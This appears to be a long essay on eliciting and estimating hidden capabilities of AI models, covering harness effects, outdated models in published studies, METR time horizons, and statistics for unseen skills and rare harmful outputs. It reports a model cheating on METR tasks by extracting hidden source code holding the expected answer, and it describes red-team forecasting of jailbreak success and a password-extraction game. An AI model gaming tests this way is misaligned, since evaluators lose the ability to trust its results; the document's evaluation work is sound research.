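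The training examples also have to be good enough. A model trained on examples written by people may learn to work as they do, even when it has a better method of its own. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to imitate the experts could make them worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and becomes more likely to use the successful ones, avoids this problem only if the model happens to try the best approach.

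Redwood concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question. A failed attempt to bring out an ability is therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the testers have recovered similar skills before.

### How large the gap is

In a September 2025 post, Alfour claimed that the newest models had many untapped abilities. In a leading reply, a reader guessed that the amount of untapped ability had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. The reader thought reinforcement learning had brought out most of the easily reached abilities, at least on the kinds of task developers train on and at the budgets they use in training. The reader was less sure about messy real-world work, where success is hard to check.

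The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this reply fairly well, although they look like strong evidence against it. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a long task, and the original harness removed that reasoning. Reinforcement learning may bring out an ability under training conditions without making it reliable under other conditions. The gap on those games was large for anyone who trusted the leaderboard, but probably much smaller for people using OpenAI's own products, which already had both settings on.

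The reply also discussed spending far more on each task, perhaps as much as a person's wages. The reader guessed that this might reveal abilities that models would otherwise show six to 12 months later. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger budget raised the measure of ability from 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated that this measure doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, so the larger budget matched roughly 13 months of progress. That is slightly more than the reader's upper guess, at a cost far below a person's wages. But the smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens was a low starting point, and hacking is one of the areas where extra computing time helps most.

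A better harness (the software around the model) seems to matter less for programming than for the puzzle games. Another reader cited scores for Claude Opus 4 on a software benchmark of 67% with little more than a command line and 74% with a better set-up. The same reader noted that METR had put a lot of work into its harnesses and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to train better models. This supports the view that better harnesses would reveal little more ability on well-studied tasks. However, the reader also took the arrival of reasoning models as a sign that earlier models had abilities that only more training could bring out.

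Readers disagreed most about messy work, such as running a simulated shop or using an ordinary computer. One had seen Claude make far fewer mistakes in Anthropic's programming tool, which has had much more development, and thought that similar effort would remove many of the mistakes elsewhere. Another replied that models might be worse at using a computer than at programming. To settle this, someone would have to keep the model and the messy task fixed while putting as much work into the harness as Anthropic has put into its programming tool, because comparing two kinds of task can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the task.

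AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so the gap grows unless evaluators raise the budget limit as models improve.

The table gives rough starting ranges for how much further elicitation would raise a recent model's score. These ranges are judgements based on a few experiments, and they assume the first test was competent. The gain may be larger for published studies that used weaker set-ups.

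| Type of task | Likely further gain |
|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 0 to 5 points, or about 10 if the user can recognise a right answer |
| Software problems with automatic tests, above about 10 million tokens | 0 to 10 points |
| Medical conversations | Close to 0 from a larger budget |
| Very hard mathematics and expert questions | 0 to 25 points |
| Hacking, from a limit of 2 or 3 million tokens | 10 to 30 points |
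| Long puzzle games, from a harness that discards reasoning | 25 to 80 points |
| Messy work that is hard to check | Unknown |

For the last row, the reader who wrote the leading reply suggested cautiously assuming that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on messy tasks as on the tasks developers train it for. This would give an evaluator an upper estimate to plan around. But she would still have to decide which programming task is as hard as running a shop, and the reader admitted that such comparisons aren't trivial to work out.

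## What published studies and everyday use reveal or miss

Most people never run an elicitation experiment. They learn what AI can do from published studies, charts that compare models, and their own chatbot use. All of these can miss much of what current models can do, and published studies often leave out the best models.

### Studies of older models

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. They searched a research index for papers published from 2022 to April 2026, then had a language model sort the 112,303 results and record which models each paper tested.

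They then compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing. They measured strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap grew by about 4 points a year, while the best available score rose by about 12.5, so the models tested in papers improved about two-thirds as fast as the best available models.

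The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't mention. Only 18% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a date. For the rest, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, and they also tried other assumptions:

| Assumed test date, if the paper gives none | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
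| 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| No assumption (only the 746 papers with a usable stated date) | 3.52 |

The last figure involves no guessing about dates, but the 746 papers may not be typical. Dates appear in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of programming papers, and researchers who record the date may be more careful about which model they choose. Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers and measuring how much their gap grows could separate these explanations. Without that check, "roughly 3 to 11 points" is a safer summary than 10.45.

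Some of the worst cases are also doubtful. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of these papers name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others just say "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5 although ChatGPT offered much better models by then. This affects the overall result less, since the median gap fell only to 9.01 points when Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date.

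This gap is between two different models, so it is not an elicitation gap. Researchers can measure an old model accurately, but readers go wrong when they treat the result as a limit on current AI. Many abstracts encourage this mistake, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.

The findings on settings bear more directly on elicitation. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts state whether it was on. A researcher who doesn't mention the setting may still have used the right one, so readers can't tell how well that researcher elicited the model's abilities.

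As an illustration only, Gringras and Salahshoor also calculate that nine downgrades could together reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, from 80.8% to 9.9%. This drop is a poor guide to the size of the elicitation gap because only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also swaps in an older model. The other six are estimates, and the calculation multiplies all nine as if they were independent.

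Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that outdated models turn up mostly in papers that say AI can't do something. After they adjusted for field, year and journal, the models in papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the best available than those in papers with positive ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Software sorted the conclusions into positive and negative, and it matched human judgement slightly less well than the researchers had required in advance.

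Even if papers reporting successes and papers reporting failures lag equally behind current models, the lag can lead readers to underestimate those models. Newer models can probably do what an older one could, such as summarise a patient's notes, but they may also succeed where it failed, which would make the negative finding out of date.

We don't know how often this happens, because the audit didn't repeat any study with a newer model. A better model might fail in the same way, since, as Gringras and Salahshoor put it, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They also didn't measure what readers believed, so they have found a likely cause of underestimation without showing how much underestimation occurs.

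### Where a test suite runs out

Tests of the newest models can also miss ability because they contain too few hard tasks. METR's time horizon is an example. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of completing a task from the time a skilled person needs for it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%.

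To find that point, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. The true figure could therefore be about half of 16 hours, so "at least" sounds firmer than it should.

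METR (2026) had already tried to prevent this problem in January, when it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

In experiments on censored records, Feiler found that people who see a score at the top of a scale tend to adjust upward too little. But near the limit of this suite, the estimate may already be too high. In March, METR (2026) examined the effect of errors in the estimated task lengths. Such errors tend to flatten the fitted curve, and when a model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. By one method, correcting for this would shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

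Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats these attempts, and METR doesn't regard any of the figures as reliable. Because a model that cheats may or may not have been able to solve the task legitimately, counting the attempt as a failure could underestimate its ability, and counting it as a success could overestimate it.

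METR has since built a new suite, and Kinniment and colleagues published the results in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the suite adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

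The longer tasks can better distinguish strong performances, but a score of zero on the evaluation-design task may hide differences among weak ones. It also doesn't show whether a better prompt or more feedback would have produced something useful.

Testers can also avoid a ceiling by using a few very hard tasks. METR (2026) used five for its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, including one based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. However, using so few tasks leaves more of the model's abilities untested.

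### What users discover, and how much they use

Users sometimes find abilities that no tester was looking for. In September 2026, Mollick described giving GPT-6 Astra a copy of his forthcoming book and asking for a trailer, without saying how to make one. The model opened Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, and built an animated scene. It also wrote a script, added voices, music and sound effects, and finished the film in 45 minutes. Mollick hadn't known that the model could operate Blender.

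His account is good evidence that the model has the ability, and some evidence that even a very experienced user can be unaware of what a model can do. He found the ability because he set a goal and let the model choose the tools. An evaluator working through a list of programs would have found it only if Blender had been on the list.

Mollick's example is much weaker evidence about how much ability remains hidden in general. He hadn't known about this ability, but OpenAI's engineers or professional animators may have. He also chose which projects to describe, and he had a book to promote.

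OpenAI's usage figures cover far more people but don't measure hidden ability. Osborne (2026) reported in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that the company's typical power user relies on about seven times more "thinking capabilities" than the typical user. OpenAI got this number by comparing how many reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, Plus subscribers used at the 95th percentile and at the median. Power users used almost three times as many of these tokens per message, so much of the sevenfold difference came from sending more messages.

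Elsewhere, OpenAI fairly describes the figure as seven times more computing power, but Fortune (2026) quotes its finance chief, Sarah Friar, misdescribing it as "seven times the amount of intelligence". A request for help with a complicated tax return will make the model reason for longer than a request for a soup recipe. The person who wanted the recipe may already have got everything they needed, so their small token count doesn't show that the model could have given a better answer.

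More reasoning doesn't always produce a better answer. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a reasoning budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference to medical conversations. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises OpenAI for equating heavier use with productivity, and points out that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its report that its measure doesn't accurately capture what the tools could do at their best.

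To learn about a model's hidden ability from its users, OpenAI would have to compare their results. It could give typical users and power users the same task and model, and have someone grade the work without knowing who did it. If the power users got much better results, the part of the difference that didn't come from their own contributions would be an elicitation gap.

### Which successes become public

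Suppose 200 people each spend a weekend trying to get more out of the same model. Twenty of them raise its score by 10 points, and the rest get no improvement. If 15 of the successful people and nine of the others write about it, readers will see 24 reports with an average gain of 6.25 points, while the average across all 200 people is 1 point. Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many attempts went unreported.

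One genuine gain of 10 points shows that a model can do better, even if many other people tried and failed. But an evaluator who wants to predict the gain for another model also needs to know about the failures, which often go unpublished. Successes may go unpublished too, because a company may keep a valuable method secret, and a researcher who brings out a dangerous ability may decide not to describe it.

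Some surprising gains come from how researchers keep score. In 2022, researchers led by Jason Wei described "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and larger ones had, often with a sudden jump in between. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from metrics that gave no partial credit. Suppose a problem has ten steps, the model's chance of getting each one right is the same, and errors are independent. A steady improvement on single steps then looks like a sudden one on whole problems:

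| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the scores of models in the GPT-3 family rose smoothly with size. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

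Wei answered that an almost correct sum is still wrong, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Du and colleagues later reported, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until a model's overall error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with smoother metrics. The choice of metric therefore seems to explain only some of the jumps.

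That dispute was about differences between models, but the arithmetic also applies to one model in two harnesses. If a better harness raises the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 90%, the score on ten-step problems roughly triples, and a modest improvement looks like a major hidden ability. The same arithmetic can also hide ability. A model that scores 0.1% on these problems may seem hopeless even though it gets half of the steps right, and someone who can check each step and retry the failures could get much more out of it.

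### The case against broad hidden ability

Sceptics can accept all these successes and still doubt that models have large hidden abilities in every area. One argument is that developers test models on the same skills they train. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this makes progress on METR's chart unlikely to carry over to other work. The post adds that the chart then had only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon significantly.

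Measurements from other fields support the sceptics. In January, METR (2026) noted that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon on software would manage only 7 to 18 minutes of visual computer work. METR attributed the gap partly to models perceiving the screen poorly, which a better prompt probably can't do much to fix.

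OpenAI counted more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in January 2026. If its models had a large, useful ability that was easy to bring out, one of those people would probably have found it. This argument is strong for abilities that show up in ordinary conversation, but much weaker for those that need special tools, expert knowledge or a large budget. Even among active users of ChatGPT's paid plan for large organisations, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

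Because models' abilities are uneven, narrow surprises are also harder to rule out. If programming skill is a poor guide to skill at running a shop, an evaluator has little reason to expect a model with a high programming score to run a shop well, and just as little reason to rule out undiscovered hacking ability in a model that runs one badly.

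## Statistical estimates of what has not been observed

A model that has failed every attempt so far may still succeed occasionally. Statisticians can use the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on how often it succeeds, and they can also estimate how many kinds of thing a sample has missed. These methods use what an evaluator has already recorded, so she doesn't have to think of the missing possibilities.

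### The rule of three

If a model has the same unknown chance of success, r, on each of n independent attempts at a task, the probability that it fails all of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit on the success rate, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures and no successes, the limit is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the model would fail all 300 attempts less than 5% of the time. The approximation works well for more than about 30 attempts. For ten failures, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

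A 1% success rate can be high enough to matter. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked and makes 300 attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the attacker's chance is below 5%, the evaluator would need about 17,500 failures, or 58 for each of the attacker's attempts.

The limit also holds only if the attempts are independent. If she tried 30 tasks ten times each, and the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, she has only 30 independent failures, and the model could still do about 10% of such tasks.

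The limit isn't a best guess at the rate. An evaluator with good reason to doubt that the model can do the task at all should expect a rate well below 1%. Unlike the rule of three, the failed-test formula accounts for such prior knowledge.

### Counting the kinds that nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to one known task. An evaluator may also want to know whether a model has kinds of skill she has never seen, and ecologists have a similar problem with species. In the early 1940s, Alexander Steven Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya and wondered how many new species he would catch in another two years.

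Suppose the evaluator reads the records of 200 sessions, each showing one kind of skill. Twelve kinds appear once, six appear twice, and the rest appear more often. Let f₁ be the number of kinds seen once, f₂ the number seen twice, and n the number of sessions. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next session shows a new kind is f₁/n, which is 12/200, or 6%. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

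This works because a session picked at random and read last would have shown her something new only if its skill appeared in no other session, as is true of 12 of the 200 (6%). With so few rare skills, the estimate is rough, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 1% to 11%.

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones, because the observed catalogue "looks like the world itself". Alfour makes a similar complaint about overhangs. The twelve kinds seen only once are a reason to think the catalogue is incomplete, even if the evaluator can't imagine what is missing.

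Anne Chao's estimate from 1984 gives a lower limit on how many kinds remain unseen:

f₁² / (2f₂) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12

The limit is exact when all the rare kinds are equally common. If some are rarer than others, the true number is higher. The estimate also varies from sample to sample, so "at least 12" holds only on average.

The evaluator can estimate roughly how often something new will turn up, but there is no matching upper limit on the number of unseen kinds. The 6% chance of something new might come from 12 kinds that each turn up in 0.5% of sessions or from 1,200 kinds that each turn up in 0.005%.

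To predict how many new kinds further sessions will show, she could use the Good–Toulmin estimate. If she plans t times as many sessions as she has already read, it predicts this many new kinds:

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − f₄t⁴ + …

Suppose four kinds appeared three times and three kinds appeared four times. For another 100 sessions (t = 0.5), the formula gives about five new kinds. For another 600 (t = 3), the first four terms add up to −153, but the number of new kinds can't be negative. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the formula performs well up to t = 1 but can become unstable beyond that.

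All these figures depend on what counts as a kind. If the evaluator treats breaking into a login page and breaking into a search page as different skills, she will count more kinds seen only once, and her estimate of what is missing will be higher. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the Good–Turing and Chao estimates to text from language models, grouping outputs by the words they share. It treats its estimates of novelty as upper limits because this grouping counts paraphrases that use different words as new ideas.

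One example of a skill may not be enough to judge it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing method to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. In the evaluator's sample, the skills seen exactly once should account for about 2f₂/n of future sessions, or another 6%. The next session therefore has about a 12% chance of showing a skill she has seen at most once.

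### Knowledge that a model has not shown

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used this approach to estimate how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model could name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases. They checked the answers against outside databases, merged different names for the same thing, and counted how often each item appeared.

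They then predicted how many new items would appear in 100 times as many answers. Their formula avoids results like −153 by shrinking the later terms of the Good–Toulmin estimate. It multiplies the term for items seen s times by the probability of at least s successes in k trials, where each trial has a 1/(t + 1) chance of success and k is the number of terms kept. With k = 4, the formula predicts 15 new kinds in the evaluator's next 600 sessions.

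This table gives some of the results for theorems:

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share already named |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has a higher estimated total because more of the theorems it named appeared only rarely. An evaluator who counted only the theorems each model named would rank GPT-3.5 higher.

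To check the method, Li and colleagues used a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems the rest contained. The longest forecast therefore covered three times as many answers as it started from. The predictions closely matched the real counts for all the models tested. This is good evidence for the method at that range, but the totals in the table rely on a forecast more than 30 times longer.

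The totals are also implausible as measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had surely learned more than the estimated 201 theorems, and it is unlikely to have learned far fewer than Mistral 7B, a much smaller model with an estimated total of 1,194. More plausibly, Claude kept repeating the same famous examples, and the method estimated how many theorems this request would eventually produce.

The experiments with different prompts support this reading, because clearer instructions and requests for longer lists raised the estimated total as well as the number of theorems named. If the estimate had covered everything a model knew, better prompts would have raised only the number named. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that naming a theorem is not the same as understanding it, so the method does not yet estimate a skill such as proving one.

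### Success over many attempts

A model's average success rate on one attempt per problem isn't enough to predict how many problems it will solve in a thousand attempts each. If a problem has success chance r on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. For a set of problems, the expected number solved depends on how much r varies between them as well as on its average.

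In every column of this table, the model solves 5% of problems on the first attempt. The two middle columns use beta distributions, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters (1, 19) and (0.1, 1.9).

| Attempts per problem | All problems equally hard | Difficulty varies somewhat | Difficulty varies a lot | 5% always solved, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
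| 20 | 64% | 51% | 23% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% | 34% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 98% | 48% | 5% |

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) showed that if problem difficulty follows a beta distribution, the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of the number of attempts, and that these curves fit real models well. In the second column, doubling a large number of attempts roughly halves the unsolved share. When difficulty varies a lot, attempts must increase about 1,000-fold to halve it.

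Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted such a distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They used more of their attempts on the hardest problems, because the easy ones help little in predicting success after many more attempts. They tested the forecasts on sets of 100 to 200 programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, for which earlier researchers had recorded 10,000 attempts per item.

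In one comparison, each method could use 10,000 attempts, about 50 to 100 per problem, to predict success over as many as 1,000 attempts per problem. The usual approach, fitting a straight line to the logarithms, sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems. An older method, which sorted the success rates into bins before fitting a distribution, consistently underestimated success over many attempts. The new method's predictions were closest to the real results.

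The older method's bins gave too much weight to very low success rates, so even a careful analyst with no psychological bias would have underestimated what the model could do by using the standard formula.

The new method could instead overestimate what a model can do. A beta distribution gives every problem some chance of success, so the method predicts that with enough attempts the model will solve everything, including problems that are beyond its ability. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't measure success rates much below one in 10,000, so it is hard to tell problems the model can't solve from very difficult ones.

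Their method also assumes that each attempt is independent of the others and has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attempts in which a model learns from its earlier failures, for example by reading error messages and repairing its code. An agent that studies how a server responded to its last attack may do much better than the forecast.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

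Some failures are too rare to find by repeating a test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour never observed during development can become prominent once enough people use a model. Using the rule of three to put an upper bound of one in a billion on the rate of such behaviour would take three billion trials in which it never appeared. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

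*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure. Two prompts may both get a refusal, but one may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. The paper forecasts how a model will behave rather than the most it can do, though refusals are one reason an ability stays hidden.

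The method converts each prompt's probability of causing the behaviour, p, into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then near the top

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives a forecast score of −(log n + b)/a for the riskiest of n future prompts.

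Along the line, the logarithm of p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. The evaluator would have seen no failures in 1,000 prompts, but she should expect the riskiest of 100,000 to cause one about a tenth of the time.

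For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, were too low 72% of the time.

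The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be extremely small. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from one model, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

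Sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activations to make it less safe. The method samples from the altered model, then counts each harmful answer for less according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. An answer that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

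Their results show that testing a model once per request can miss many harmful responses. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it was sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. Rewording a request could have an even larger effect. For one request, it raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

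Angell and colleagues also used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. The test was easier than it sounds because the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests, and the split seems to have been random. Almost every "unseen" request would therefore have had other versions of it in the first group.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast of Jones and colleagues on toxic prompts from real users. They measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

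Their analysis helps explain why the same method can forecast too high or too low. If the scores follow a straight line, the usual way of fitting it tends to put the forecast slightly too high. If the test lacks a rare and much riskier kind of prompt, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

They demonstrated this with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Prompts designed by a computer to break the model made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Fine-tuning the model to make its worst failures more predictable reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But this training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't improve forecasts for kinds of prompt that nobody has found.

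### When the next session differs from the last

All these methods assume that future trials come from the same source as past ones. Whether a change in the source matters depends on how it affects the things that had not yet appeared, as in the case of the evaluator's 200 sessions.

If the next sessions come from the same users with the same prompts and software, the 6% estimate applies directly, and reading more sessions will make it more precise.

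Suppose the mix of users changes, so that programmers, who made up a tenth of the old sessions, make up three-tenths of the new ones. If no kind of session becomes more than three times as common, the chance that the next session shows a new skill is at most three times as high, or 18%. Likewise, a 1% limit from the rule of three becomes 3%.

Schwarzer and Niekum derive a similar correction for forecasts of the worst case. If risky prompts will be at most ten times as common in use as in the test, the evaluator can make the forecast for ten times as many prompts. This limit must apply to the risky prompts specifically, because, as they prove, two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common measures of overall similarity and still have very different worst cases.

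A new tool can make even this correction useless. Suppose the model could not run code in the first 200 sessions, and the evaluator then gives it a code interpreter. Skills that need the interpreter could not appear in those sessions, so their earlier frequency was zero, and multiplying zero by any factor cannot give their current frequency. If 50 of the next 200 sessions show new kinds of skill, the rate of surprises is 25%, though the estimate of 6% could still have been right for the model without the interpreter.

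More data from the old set-up would not have helped. After 20,000 sessions without the interpreter, every kind of skill seen there might have appeared many times. The Good–Turing estimate would then be zero, yet adding the interpreter would still reveal just as many new skills. Likewise, 300 failures in one harness put no limit on the success rate in a better one.

The evaluator can extend the method by counting harnesses instead of sessions. Suppose she tests the model in 20 harnesses from different teams, and eight kinds of skill appear in only one harness each. The next harness should then reveal about 0.4 new kinds on average (8/20), as long as it resembles the first 20. This estimate accounts for ordinary differences between teams, but not for a new idea that changes what they all do. Before 2022, a sample of prompts that never asked a model to work step by step would have given no estimate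 of how much that request could improve its arithmetic.

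## How to form and test a judgement about an unmeasured capability

An evaluator can't know how many surprises a new kind of harness will bring, but she may still have to advise a company on whether to release a model. She can reach a usable probability by working in a fixed order. She states the claim, asks what her test could have detected, looks up how much similar results rose in retests, and lists what she doesn't know. She then sets aside some probability for being wrong about all of this, and records her forecast so that someone can score it.

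### Stating the claim and examining the test

No test result could disprove the claim that "this model may be better at hacking than it looks," so an evaluator should make a forecast that someone can check, such as "By 1 December 2027, five engineers with $100,000 of computing time and any public tool will get this version of the model to solve at least half of these 200 hacking tasks, without seeing the answers." The evaluator should also name the team that will try, and treat the forecast as void if nobody does. Otherwise, a cancelled re-test would make the forecast come out false, which would look like evidence that the model has no hidden hacking ability.

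The forecast should assume the same resources as the people she worries about would have. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, is available from the Future of Life Institute. It describes one kind of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The code applies this description to outsiders who might attack a developer, but it is specific enough to use for people who might misuse a model.

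The next quantity is the detection probability, the chance that the original test would have revealed the ability. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), an evaluator who concludes from failed tests that a model isn't dangerous must assume that she has thought of every way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails her test tasks also can't do the dangerous thing itself, and that she has brought out the model's full abilities. The second assumption is false if the model could skip the technical attack and trick an employee into revealing a password.

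Barnett and Thiergart think an evaluator may be able to justify the assumption about elicitation when she is worried about human attackers. She only has to get more out of the model than they could, and she can fine-tune it and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If she is worried that the model might act on its own, she has to get close to its true limit, and they don't see how anyone could show that she had. She can still give the assumption a probability. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that her test would have caught the ability, she can use that number.

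Reading the records of failed runs is often the easiest way to improve this estimate. The EU code says that testers should have engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, and suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Testers might find, for example, that the harness deletes the model's reasoning.

### Comparable results and specific unknowns

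The evaluator can then look at how much similar scores have risen in the past. She should choose which scores to compare before learning how much they rose, and keep those that nobody managed to improve. AISI has its researchers report failed elicitation attempts as well as successful ones, which gives later teams a fairer sample than published successes alone would.

If k of n comparable results rose far enough, Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate for the next one, (k + 1) / (n + 2). The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if you start by treating every possible rate as equally likely. Unlike the raw share, k/n, the estimate is never exactly 0% or 100%, and with very few cases it stays close to 50%. If neither of two comparable results rose far enough, it is still 25%, mostly because of the starting assumption.

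Writing down specific unknowns, as in the "consider the unknowns" experiments, helps her decide whether to change this estimate. Suppose she has never run the model with a large budget. If the comparable models hadn't been run with one either when they were first tested, their later gains already include the effect of larger budgets, and raising her estimate would count that effect twice. An unknown should change the estimate only if it sets this model apart from the comparable ones. For example, this model may be the first that can write its own tools. She should explain why the score might not rise in as much detail as why it might, because describing only one side in detail makes that side seem more likely.

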